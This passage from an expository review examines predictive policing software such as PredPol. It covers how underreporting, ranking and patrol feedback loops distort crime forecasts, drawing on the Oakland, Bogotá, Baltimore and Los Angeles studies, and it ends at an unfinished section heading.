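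The model divides each recorded crime between background and aftershock in shares that add up to one, so the totals for background crimes and aftershocks together equal the number of recorded crimes. Unrecorded crimes add nothing to either total. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes PredPol as predicting where incidents will be reported or discovered, rather than where crime will happen.

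In the trials, the software reran this estimate at 4 a.m. each day, using the previous 365 days of records, and listed the top twenty boxes for each shift. The list changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the boxes on a given day appeared again the next day, and 62% were still there a month later. Of the boxes that analysts picked, 27% appeared again the next day and 3% a month later. This suggests the software's rankings depended mostly on the background rate, which is close to a count of the past year's records. A burst of heavy enforcement could therefore influence the forecast for a year.

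Other evidence suggests that aftershocks matter less than PredPol's marketing implied. The French seismologist David Marsan, whose earthquake research had influenced PredPol, tested his own algorithm on Chicago burglaries for Benbouzid (2016), in *Who Benefits from the Crime*. Triggering accounted for only 1.7% of future burglaries in the best model, and he doubted that such models could beat a smoothed hot-spot map. In a Pittsburgh field experiment that Akpinar and colleagues describe, a simple moving average of past counts captured more crime than a self-exciting model. Mohler and colleagues, by contrast, report that their model beats kernel density estimation. Which method does best probably depends on the city and the crime, but all of these comparisons judge forecasts by recorded crime. The Los Angeles and Kent trials counted a prediction as successful if a crime that police knew about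 fell inside the box. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that all their target crimes are underreported, and argue that this affected the software and the analysts equally. That argument is reasonable for comparing the two, but the trials can't show whether either found the places with the most offences.

Missing records can also change a self-exciting model's estimates. Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, with known parameters, deleted the unreported crimes and fitted the usual model to the rest. In the simulation, each crime triggered about 0.94 others after an average of five days. The fitted values imply about 0.27 others after an average of 25 days. Six years of data gave much the same estimates as two. Not all of the error comes from non-reporting, because the researchers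 had already deleted some simulated crimes to match the number of victims in a survey. But missing reports could plausibly shift the estimates in this direction. If the middle burglary in a chain of three is missing, the first and third look unrelated, or the third looks like a delayed effect of the first.

### How ranking enlarges a gap

Departments send extra patrols only to the top-ranked boxes, so a modest gap in predicted counts can become a much larger gap in patrols. In the three Los Angeles divisions, the twenty boxes covered 0.4% to 1.3% of the area.

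South has 21% more recorded crime than North. If all the boxes within a district had the same count, every box in South would rank above every box in North. A department with fewer cars than there are boxes in South would then send every car to South. Real districts are less uniform, so suppose that each has five areas, with its 1,000 offences spread unevenly between them.

| Area | Offences in each district | Recorded in North (43%) | Recorded in South (52%) |
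|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 129 | 156 |
| 2 | 260 | 112 | 135 |
| 3 | 200 | 86 | 104 |
| 4 | 140 | 60 | 73 |
| 5 | 100 | 43 | 52 |

With two cars, the department sends both to South. One goes to South's second area, which has 260 offences, even though North's worst area has 300. A third and fourth car would both go to North, leaving the districts with two each. Ranking therefore does the most damage when patrols are scarce and the places near the cut-off have similar counts.

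Departments can limit the effect by giving each district a quota. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction where PredPol selected the 24 highest-risk boxes in each police district for each shift. Under that rule, North would get 24 boxes however low its counts were. The quota doesn't limit the effect between neighbourhoods in the same district, because only the district's 24 highest-risk boxes get a patrol.

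Akpinar and colleagues measured the effect of ranking in a simulation of Bogotá, where a survey of about 10,000 people gives separate reporting rates for 19 districts. They simulated six years of crime, kept only the share that victims in each district would have reported, and fitted a model similar to PredPol's. Each day they selected the 50 boxes with the highest forecasts, about 6% of the city, and compared them with the 50 with the highest true expected crime. The simulation contained no patrols and no police discoveries, so differences in victims' reporting caused the errors.

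The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, 13%. The model gave it only 20% of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, got 126% of what it should have had. Kennedy's reporting rate was about twice Usaquén's, but its percentage of hot spots was about six times as high. A simple moving average produced similar errors, which is good evidence that the errors came from the data and the ranking rather than from PredPol's formula.

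Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each forecast by the local reporting rate. This brought most districts closer to the right number of hot spots, but the hot spots were often in the wrong boxes. In a district where 13% of crimes are reported, one recorded crime becomes 7.7 estimated crimes, while a box where nobody happened to report a crime stays near zero. Fixing this would take a separate survey for every box.

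### The Oakland study

*To predict and serve?*, by Lum and Isaac, is the best-known test of how police records affect a forecast. The earlier comparison between drug use and drug arrests in Oakland comes from this paper. Lum and Isaac worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which studies human rights violations.

Lum and Isaac's "To Predict and Serve?" combined a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents built from census data to match Oakland's real one, with answers to the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid laid over the city. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across Oakland, and the squares with more users were mostly those with more people. In the police records for 2010, however, drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters, around West Oakland and International Boulevard,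 than in the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records. For each day of 2011, the algorithm used earlier records to predict the next day's drug crime in every square. Lum and Isaac counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It mostly flagged squares where the police had already recorded a disproportionate share of drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

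The twofold figure is much smaller than the 200-fold one because it compares groups of residents rather than places, and people of every race live both inside and outside the flagged squares. If 10% of Black residents and 5% of white residents lived in flagged squares, for example, the ratio would be two, no matter how much arrests differed between squares.

Lum and Isaac first assumed that sending officers to a square would not change how much crime they recorded there. In a second run, they increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm had sent patrols and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. Over the year, the predicted rate in targeted squares rose further above the rate elsewhere than it had in the first run. Because they assumed the 20% increase, the second run shows how the algorithm responds to extra records but not how many extra records patrols produce.

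"The algorithm did exactly what we asked," Lum says in Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*; it found the patterns in police records. She would prefer that police use pins on a map, which show plainly what the data are and don't lend a computer's authority to a biased pattern. That is a good argument for transparency, but a pin map of the same drug records would have shown the same two clusters. In a simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found bias in both kernel density maps and PredPol.

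### Objections to the Oakland study

In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected that the company did not use drug arrests. PredPol forecast crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults. Oakland had set aside $75,000 for predictive policing software but had not bought PredPol. The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018) criticized commentators for treating a hypothetical model as a description of what Oakland's police were doing.

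Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare the police data with a health survey. She added that a National Institute of Justice forecasting competition asked entrants to predict drug crime. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company's predictions included drug crime. The emails weaken PredPol's denial, but they were a sales pitch and don't show that any department used such a forecast. The objection is therefore right about Oakland, and probably about most of PredPol's customers, but it does not make drug forecasts any safer. According to The Appeal, PredPol avoided drug crimes and arrests because it knew the results would be discriminatory.

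Another criticism is that the map of drug users places people where they live, although they may use or buy drugs elsewhere. HRDAG cites research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues, and notes that about 65% of the police incidents involved possession rather than sale. Some of the concentration could still be real, particularly if drug markets operated in the two clusters, but a 200-fold difference is hard to explain that way. If the clusters covered a twentieth of the city, and half of all drug use in the rest of the city moved into them, use would be about 21 times as dense inside the clusters as outside. The study's exact map of drug use is doubtful, but its conclusion that police records exaggerated the differences between neighbourhoods seems sound.

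MacDonald also argued that crime reports are more objective than arrests, because police file them after they have completed an investigation and believe they have identified the person responsible. Most burglary reports do not fit that description, since they begin with a victim's call and often never name a suspect. HRDAG answered that the Oakland data were crime reports, including drug incidents that led to no arrest. The article had called them arrests to keep the language simple. This resolves the factual complaint, but drug reports, unlike most burglary reports, still depend on where officers look.

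HRDAG claims more broadly that any unevenly recorded data will produce the same problem. The claim is mathematically right, and the Bogotá simulation confirms it for crimes that victims report. But the errors need not always send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research that found victims were most likely to report an assault when both they and the offender were Black, and that found no consistent link between neighbourhood poverty and reporting. Benbouzid worries that software trained on victims' complaints will send too few patrols to communities that have given up on calling the police. Some of Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore runs, which used records of all crimes, sent a larger share of officers to white neighbourhoods.

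PredPol's founders, Brantingham and colleagues, defend forecasts based on crimes that the public reports, but concede that "pessimism may be warranted" if a model uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue. The two sides therefore disagree less about drug crime than their exchange suggests, and the Oakland study is strong evidence that a drug-crime forecast would mostly reproduce past enforcement. Its twofold racial gap is weak evidence about a burglary forecast, where the error could be smaller or even in the opposite direction.

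## How patrols and predictions reinforce each other

In their second Oakland run, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would raise recorded drug crime by 20%, and the predicted rates then diverged. Ensign and colleagues built a simpler model that needs no such figure, because officers can discover incidents only where they are, and this alone produces extra records. This creates a feedback loop in which predictions direct patrols, patrols produce records, and those records train the next predictions. The model can be solved exactly, so researchers can work out when the loop runs away, when it settles down and, with a small change, when it reverses.

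### The urn model

A city has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and spends the day in the area it represents. If she discovers an incident there, she adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

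Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn and have studied it for decades. Like PredPol, it sends more patrols to places with more records, but it leaves out PredPol's aftershocks and background rates. Ensign and colleagues also made the generous assumption that officers who visit an area discover incidents at a rate that matches the true crime rate, and no one in the model is prejudiced. The test is whether an area with 60% of the crime ends up with 60% of the patrols.

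If the two areas have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols, but the urn does not tend towards an even split. When 60% of the balls are red, the officer visits A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of the new balls are red. The share of red balls fluctuates randomly at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and eventually it settles. The final share is random and follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, whose average is the share of red balls at the start.

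If the urn starts with the 430 records from North and the 520 from South, the two invented districts with equal crime, South's long-run share of patrols will average 54.7% and will probably fall between 52% and 58%. On average, the original distortion stays the same size. If the urn started with only four records from North and five from South, chance would matter much more, and South could plausibly end up with anywhere from 25% to 85% of the patrols.

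### Why a small difference runs away

Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding an incident and a visit to B an 11% chance. B has 52.4% of the crime (11 ÷ 21), so it should get 52.4% of the patrols. If the department started with that allocation, 1,000 visits would include 476 to A, producing about 48 records, and 524 to B, producing about 58. B's share of the new records would be 54.7%, and its share of patrols would start to rise, because its higher crime rate increases both the number of visits and the number of records per visit.

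The same thing happens at any split. If *x* is B's share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball comes from B is:

0.11*x* ÷ [0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)]

This is larger than *x* whenever *x* is between 0 and 1, so B's share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of urn models, gives the same limit and adds that records from the other area never stop, although their share of the total approaches zero.

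The proof concerns the eventual outcome, which takes an extremely long time to reach when the rates are this close. Ignoring chance, B's records grow as the 1.1th power of A's. If each area starts with 100 records, B's share will reach 60% only after about 135,000 visits, or about 18 years for a department making twenty visits a day. Both areas would have changed many times by then, so the 10% and 11% example is a poor guide to what a real department would see.

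Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the areas differ more and when old records are dropped. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, starting with 609 and 379 balls. They set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, based on Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed every day. Within 1,000 days nearly all patrols were going to the first area, which should have had 56.7% based on the true rates. A rough calculation puts its share after 1,000 days at about 94% with this removal and about 70% without it. Keeping old records slows the loop because they dilute those from recent patrols.

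Forgetting also changes the result for two areas with equal crime rates. One of them will eventually lose all its patrols, because the officer can never draw an area's colour again after its last record expires.

### Adding residents' reports

Few departments rely on discovered incidents alone. Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, and those reports keep adding balls for the area she did not visit. Let *a* and *b* be the crime rates in A and B, and let *D* and *R* be the weights the model gives to discovered and reported incidents, with *D* + *R* = 1. For now, assume that residents of each area report crimes at its true crime rate.

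If *x* is A's share of patrols, A gains on average *xDa* + *Ra* balls a day and B gains (1 − *x*)*Db* + *Rb*. The urn settles when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

*D*(*b* − *a*)*x*² + [*D*(*a* − *b*) − *R*(*a* + *b*)]*x* + *Ra* = 0

With the Oakland rates and equal weights, this becomes:

−0.435*x*² − 2.82*x* + 1.845 = 0

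One root is negative, so it cannot be a share. The other is 0.599, so the busier area ends up with 59.9% of patrols when it should have 56.7%, an error of about 3 percentage points. With discovered incidents alone, the error was 43 points.

Ensign and colleagues gave reports and discoveries equal weight, but the same equation gives the result for any mixture of the two. Equal weights do not produce equal numbers of records, because reports come in from both areas every day, while discoveries come only from the one police patrol that day.

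| Weight on reports | Reports as a share of new records | Busier area's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 97% |
| 10% | 17% | 78% |
| 25% | 39% | 66% |
| 50% | 66% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 95% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 56.7% |

Reports remove most of the runaway feedback in this model. A burglary forecast belongs near the bottom of the table, since victims report most of the burglaries that police record, while a drug possession forecast belongs near the top. Reports also remove the randomness that appeared when crime rates were equal. With any weight on reports above zero, two areas with equal crime rates eventually get half the patrols each, whatever their starting records.

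Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that some error always remains unless the model ignores discoveries or the areas have equal crime rates. But an error of 3 points would be hard to notice in a real city. Differences in how readily residents report crime, which the calculation assumes do not exist, could easily cause larger errors, as they did in the Bogotá simulation.

### Correcting the records for patrols

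If officers spend 90% of their time in A, discovering 90% of incidents there is not evidence that A has more crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by having the officer draw a second ball after discovering an incident and record the incident only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. An incident discovered in A is therefore recorded with a probability equal to B's share of the balls, and vice versa.

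Suppose both areas have a 10% chance of an incident per visit and A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. The officer finds 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. She keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which leaves nine from each. The data now show equal crime rates, and patrols gradually move back towards an even split.

Discarding 82 of 100 incidents wastes data. The alternative is to keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method, called Horvitz–Thompson weighting, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The estimate for B will be less reliable than the one for A because it is based on only ten incidents.

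The correction leaves reported incidents in because they do not depend on where the officer is. In the simulated urns, patrol shares then settled at the right values, with or without reports. Ensign and colleagues also tried the method on PredPol's algorithm, filtering its input data without changing the software. Each day the algorithm learned from the previous 180 days of records, and the simulation sent the officer to one of two areas at random, with probabilities proportional to their predictions. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected allocations varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones were still noisy but varied around the right value.

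The method works only if every area has some chance of a patrol. If a department sends cars only to the top twenty boxes, patrols discover no crimes in the other boxes, and weighting a count of zero can't produce an estimate. The department would have to send some patrols to those other boxes at random.

The correction also fails when reports are skewed. Suppose North and South have equal crime and equal corrected discoveries, at 100 each. If North's residents report 400 offences and South's only 290, the totals are 500 and 390, and South gets 44% of the patrols instead of half. The filter doesn't adjust reports, so it can't correct this skew. It also can't correct for differences in what officers do on arrival. If they search twice as many people per visit in South, they will discover more crime per visit there, and the corrected data will still show more crime in South. Ensign and colleagues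 acknowledge that their solution may not work once reports and discoveries stop tracking true crime rates.

### Patrolling in order to learn

A department could interpret its records perfectly and still learn too little from them. In *Predictive Enforcement*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) model a neighbourhood that switches at random between a high-crime state and a safe one. The department can't see which state the neighbourhood is in, but it updates its estimate correctly after every detected crime and every patrol that finds none, so it never mistakes a lack of patrols for a lack of crime. Patrolling the neighbourhood takes officers away from work elsewhere.

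Many departments would probably use what Che and colleagues call the greedy policy, which is to patrol whenever the current estimate of crime justifies the cost. If a department learns only from its own patrols, this policy does no better in the long run than ignoring the data, because the department can get stuck in one of two ways. It may stop patrolling and never discover that crime has returned, or it may cut back until patrolling is worth the same as staying away, so that it gains nothing from the cutback.

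The best policy is to patrol somewhat more than the current estimate justifies, because each patrol also provides information. A greedy department, which considers only the current estimate, therefore neglects places whose crime rate is uncertain and sends too many officers to places with a reputation for crime. This can happen even when the department is unprejudiced and its statistics are sound. Residents' reports reduce the error, as they did in the urn model, because they let the department learn about places it does not patrol. The fewer reports it receives, the less it gains from using data at all.

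The model has only one uncertain neighbourhood, which has no crime in its safe state, so it cannot be used to estimate how large the error would be in a real city. But it suggests that correcting the data is not enough, and that the department also has to choose patrols that produce useful data.

### Patrols that prevent crime

In the urn model, patrols don't change how much crime an area has. Police send patrols to hot spots because they expect them to deter crime, and patrols in PredPol boxes do seem to have prevented some serious crime, as the next section describes. Deterrence weakens the feedback loop because a prevented burglary adds no record to the data behind the predictions.

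In a hypothetical area with 1,000 burglaries a year, residents report 40% of them and police discover 5% of the rest, so the recording rate is 43%. Extra patrols then double the discovery rate to 10%, which raises the recording rate to 46%. The table compares this area with one that has 1,000 drug possession offences a year, where residents report none of the offences and police discover them at the same rates.

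| Recorded offences | Before extra patrols | Extra patrols, no deterrence | Extra patrols prevent 10% of offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 430 | 460 | 414 |
| Drug possession | 50 | 100 | 90 |

Without deterrence, both counts rise and the next forecast leads to even more patrols. If patrols prevent a tenth of offences, the burglary count falls below its starting point, so the forecast drops and the patrols move away. The drug count still rises by 80%, so the loop continues for drug offences.

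In general, the loop reverses when the share of offences that patrols prevent exceeds 1 − (old recording rate ÷ new recording rate). In this example, the threshold is 6.5% for burglary and 50% for drug possession, and few patrols could prevent half of all drug possession.

A reversed loop can also mislead a department, because the lower count reflects burglaries with patrols in place, and burglaries may return once the cars leave. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (Hao, Mily and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which each burglary makes nearby houses more attractive to burglars for a while, as in PredPol's theory. Police move towards places with more crime in data that arrive late, and their presence makes burglary less likely.

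The outcome depends heavily on the delay, which the model expresses as a multiple of the time a burglary's effect on nearby houses takes to fade. With a delay of 0.5, burglary settled at a steady level, evenly spread across the map. A delay of 5 produced regular cycles. Police suppressed one hot spot but arrived too late to stop the next, so each place was alternately over- and under-policed. Under one set of conditions, these cycles began at a delay of about 2.5. With a delay of 50, the hot spots moved erratically. Hao and colleagues conclude that prompt data did more than extra officers to keep crime stable.

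Delay in this model works like a running average of past crime. PredPol updated its predictions daily, but its rankings depended mostly on a year of records that were on average six months old. If the effect of a burglary fades in about ten days, that delay is roughly eighteen times the fading time. The comparison is loose, since PredPol also gave recent crimes extra weight, but relying on a long record of past crime may be a drawback here even though it slowed the runaway feedback in the urn model.

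The data in this model are delayed but eventually include every burglary. The urn model instead has incomplete records and no deterrence. Real patrols both prevent crime and change how much of it police record, and neither model includes both effects.

Che and colleagues also consider deterrence by letting offenders respond to the amount of enforcement they expect. In this case, patrolling to learn reduces crime further, because offenders know the department has an extra reason to patrol. The advantage disappears if offenders can make the same predictions as the police.

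### More areas and looser patrols

Ensign and colleagues expect the same runaway feedback with many areas as with two. In an urn with fifty colours, one for each area, the colour with the highest discovery rate still gains balls fastest.

Real areas affect one another, but the urn treats A's crime rate as independent of patrols in B. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?*, tested this kind of assumption in Bogotá by randomly assigning 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services, both or neither. Security improved on the treated streets, but the effects on other streets outweighed the improvement. If patrols push burglaries into the next street, recorded crime falls in one box and rises in its neighbour, and the next forecast shifts towards the neighbour. Hot spots would then move, as in the delayed-data model,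 and patrols would be less likely to concentrate in one place. Displacement may not happen in every city.

The urn also assumes that patrols follow predictions in exact proportion. Franchini gives a more general formula, which he applies to several kinds of feedback. If *x* is A's share of the records, and *a* and *b* are the discovery rates, the chance that the next record comes from A is:

*axᵠ* ÷ [*axᵠ* + *b*(1 − *x*)*ᵠ*]

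Applied to policing, the exponent *q* describes how sharply patrols respond to records. The original urn has *q* = 1. With discovery rates of 10% and 11% again, other values lead to very different results:

| How patrols respond to records | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their square root (*q* = 0.5) | B gets about 55% of new records; no runaway |
| In exact proportion (*q* = 1) | B's share approaches 100% |
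| In proportion to their square (*q* = 2) | A takes over if it starts with a clear enough lead, otherwise B |

In the last row, ignoring chance, the tipping point is a 10% lead in A's starting records. A place with less crime can then attract nearly all the patrols because police recorded more of its crime in the past. In the extreme case, a department always sends its only car to the area with the most records, so the area that starts ahead gets every patrol from the first day. Using a ranked list of boxes is closer to this extreme than to dividing patrols in proportion to records, so the urn model may understate the problem for departments that follow such lists strictly.

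Many departments don't follow crime forecasts strictly. Hao and colleagues found that Chicago's burglary hot spots moved between two consecutive quarters of 2025, but the number of officers assigned to each small patrol area barely changed. Staffing figures don't show where officers drive during a shift, so patrols may have been more flexible than they suggest. Still, a department with rigid staffing responds weakly to any forecast, which limits the feedback loop between predictions and patrols.

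### The Baltimore simulation

Semsar and colleagues tested this feedback loop with crime records from Baltimore, a largely segregated city whose police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two hot-spot maps based on kernel density estimation, one using the past month's crimes and the other the past year's. Each method assigned officers to neighbourhoods every day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. The crimes those officers detected then went into the data for the next day's forecast.

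The simulation had eight settings, one for each combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without residents' reports. In the settings with reports, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. The researchers ran each method twenty times in each setting. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected. To measure racial fairness, they compared the average share of officers in Black and white neighbourhoods, both on its own and relative to the neighbourhoods' share of crime. They also measured how unevenly officers were spread across all neighbourhoods, regardless of racial make-up.

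PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in officers relative to crime in six settings, and the smallest racial gap in officers alone in five. The following figures are averages from a wider set of runs, with reporting rates from zero to 60%.

| Measure | PredPol compared with one-month map | PredPol compared with one-year map |
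|---|---|---|
| Crimes detected | 27.5% more | 4.6% more |
| Racial gap in officers | 5.0% smaller | 11.6% smaller |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 5.3% smaller | 9.7% smaller |
| Unevenness between neighbourhoods | 11.5% smaller | 0.3% smaller |

Much of PredPol's accuracy advantage over the one-month map seems to come from using more data. An ordinary map built from a year of records detected almost as many crimes as PredPol and spread officers almost as evenly. The one-year map's racial gaps were larger, though, so the extra data did not improve every measure.

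PredPol's lead also shrank over time. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. PredPol's allocation across neighbourhoods became more uneven in all eight settings, while the one-month map's did so in six and the one-year map's in three. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could therefore become the less fair choice over a longer period.

That warning is reasonable when PredPol is compared with the one-year map, whose spread of officers across neighbourhoods changed about half as fast. It is weaker for the one-month map. When the researchers varied the reporting rate, the one-month map changed fastest on two of the four fairness measures and PredPol on the other two. These speeds also don't show whether a gap was closing or growing.

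Some racial gaps closed, in every case because patrols had started out favouring neighbourhoods of one race and were drifting towards the other. The gap would shrink until the two were level and might then grow again in the opposite direction. Real crime patterns also shifted during the 300 days, so the bias did not build up steadily as it does in the urn model.

The type of crime changed which neighbourhoods attracted patrols. With aggravated assault records, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods in most settings. Of the ten neighbourhoods that most often had a larger share of officers than of crime, all but Downtown were Black. With all crime records, patrols drifted mostly towards white neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, most likely because white neighbourhoods made up more of the city's hotspots for all crime than for assault. This drift was a change over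 time, and Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations.

The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so its baseline for measuring fairness includes any bias already in those records. It also assumes that the reporting rate is the same in every neighbourhood and that patrols deter no one. Its patrols are very effective, since *k* officers in a neighbourhood detect each crime there with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ, which is 50% for one officer and 88% for three. Semsar and colleagues chose 0.5 as a neutral value because they had no reliable estimate, but real officers discover a much smaller share of burglaries. The loop in Baltimore would probably be weaker than the simulated one, at least for crimes that victims usually report.

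The comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the size of the effects, because all three methods were tested under the same assumptions. The comparison is good evidence that hot-spot maps have feedback loops too. The finding about white neighbourhoods depends on where crime occurs in one city and may not hold elsewhere.

### Does the data or the model cause the loop?

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that a model can create a biased feedback loop even when its data are unbiased. They applied PredPol's formula to simulated crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so there were no real hot spots. To represent the effect of patrols, they raised each crime's chance of being recorded above a base level in cells where the model predicted more crime.

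A cell that happened to have a few extra crimes got a higher prediction, so a larger share of its crimes was recorded, which raised its prediction further. The loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still random everywhere.

The simulated conditions favoured a feedback loop. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, whereas a real PredPol box might have one burglary a month. When the simulation used crime numbers based on British police data, the loop was weaker, but recorded crime also bore little relation to true crime. The split did not appear when the basic recording rate was high and patrols added little to it. This agrees with the urn model, in which residents' reports removed most of the runaway feedback.

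In a small test where predictions did not affect the recording of crimes, PredPol's formula correctly treated the random crimes as background and found no hot spots. Chapman and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop comes from sending police where the model predicts crime. Semsar and colleagues object that the test undermines the claim that the model is to blame, because it changed the data but not the model.

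The objection is right that a feedback loop can develop without the earthquake formula. The urn model has no aftershocks but still produces runaway feedback, and Baltimore's hot-spot maps produced loops without any theory that one crime triggers another. But Chapman and colleagues are right that a loop does not need biased data to start. Chance differences between places are enough if the model sends patrols to places with more records and those patrols then add records. The choice of model affects how quickly the loop develops and how many places it reaches.

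*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a comparison between crime and earthquake prediction. Earthquake models work well partly because seismographs are everywhere, so an earthquake is recorded wherever it happens. Crime data lack this coverage, because a patrol car is more like a seismograph that scientists keep moving to the site of the last tremor. The comparison fits drug possession much better than burglary.

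Training a model only on residents' reports would break this feedback loop, unless patrols also changed how willing people were to call the police. Uneven reporting would still distort the forecasts, as in the Bogotá simulation. A department that replaced PredPol with a hot-spot map but kept using incidents that officers discover would still have both problems.

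## What deployed systems have shown

The simulations in the previous section depended on assumptions about how many crimes patrols discover and how many they prevent. Field data can replace some of those assumptions with measurements. The available studies cover a randomised trial, a natural experiment, a leaked archive of predictions and a forecasting model that its makers used to look for bias in policing.

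### Algorithm against analyst

Software could add to racial disparity in arrests by sending officers to places a human analyst would not choose. The Los Angeles police tested software against analysts in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and an analyst separately picked twenty boxes on a map, and officers received one of the two sets at random. The officers did not know which method had produced their map. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

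In 2018, Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on 261 analyst days with arrests on 249 algorithm days. Two of the three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol. The table totals the study's figures for the three divisions, with one division's algorithm days scaled up to match its larger number of analyst days.

| Arrests of Black, Latino and white people | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
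|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions: total | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Inside the boxes: total | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

Across whole divisions, the racial mix of arrests was almost identical on algorithm days and other days. However, only 6% of the arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely have moved the overall shares. Inside the boxes, where the figures are more relevant, the Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher on algorithm days. Chance could easily explain that difference, according to a test that made the comparison within each division (p = 0.40).

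The trial found no evidence that the software made the racial mix of arrests worse, but the numbers were too small to rule out a noticeable shift inside the boxes. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. A rough 95% margin for the change runs from a 4-point decrease to a 17-point increase.

The lack of difference also does not show that either method was unbiased. If Black residents committed 30% of the offences in a division but made up 41% of arrests under both methods, the trial would still have found no difference. Analysts and software used much the same police records, so they could easily share errors. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, though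 they think these were unlikely to have risen while arrests did not.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, while total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar under the two methods in two divisions, but in the third the rate was 8.5% under the algorithm and 14.9% under the other method.

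The crime counts behind those percentages are puzzlingly high. Southwest's algorithm boxes reportedly had 1,937 crimes over 117 days, or nearly 17 a day. The Los Angeles police record about 180,000 crimes a year across 21 divisions, an average of about 23 a day per division, yet the boxes covered only around 1% of the area. The counts may cover a longer period than the trial days, but the paper does not say so. The comparison of arrests per crime therefore deserves less weight than the simple arrest counts.

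The trial also could not test long-run feedback, because the method changed at random from day to day. The algorithm's data included crimes recorded on analyst days, and analysts could see crimes recorded on algorithm days. Any distortion that built up would have affected both methods and cancelled out in the comparison. A test of feedback would have to assign each district to a single method for several years and keep the districts' data separate. It would probably also need to predict other types of crime, because residents' reports weaken the feedback loop for burglary and car theft.

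At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's boxes and 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the algorithm's reduction was statistically significant. But the difference between the two reductions was not significant, so the trial does not establish that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did.

A later trial in Montevideo, Uruguay, found no significant reduction in crime from an American prediction system compared with local analysts, according to Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*. In Los Angeles, where prediction was in routine use, an audit by the police department's inspector general found that officers spent 41% more time in predicted areas in 2018 than in 2017, while vehicle-related crime fell by only 3%, according to Law360 Canada. The audit had no control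 group, and the department's two systems for measuring patrol time often disagreed widely.

### What happens when police receive a box

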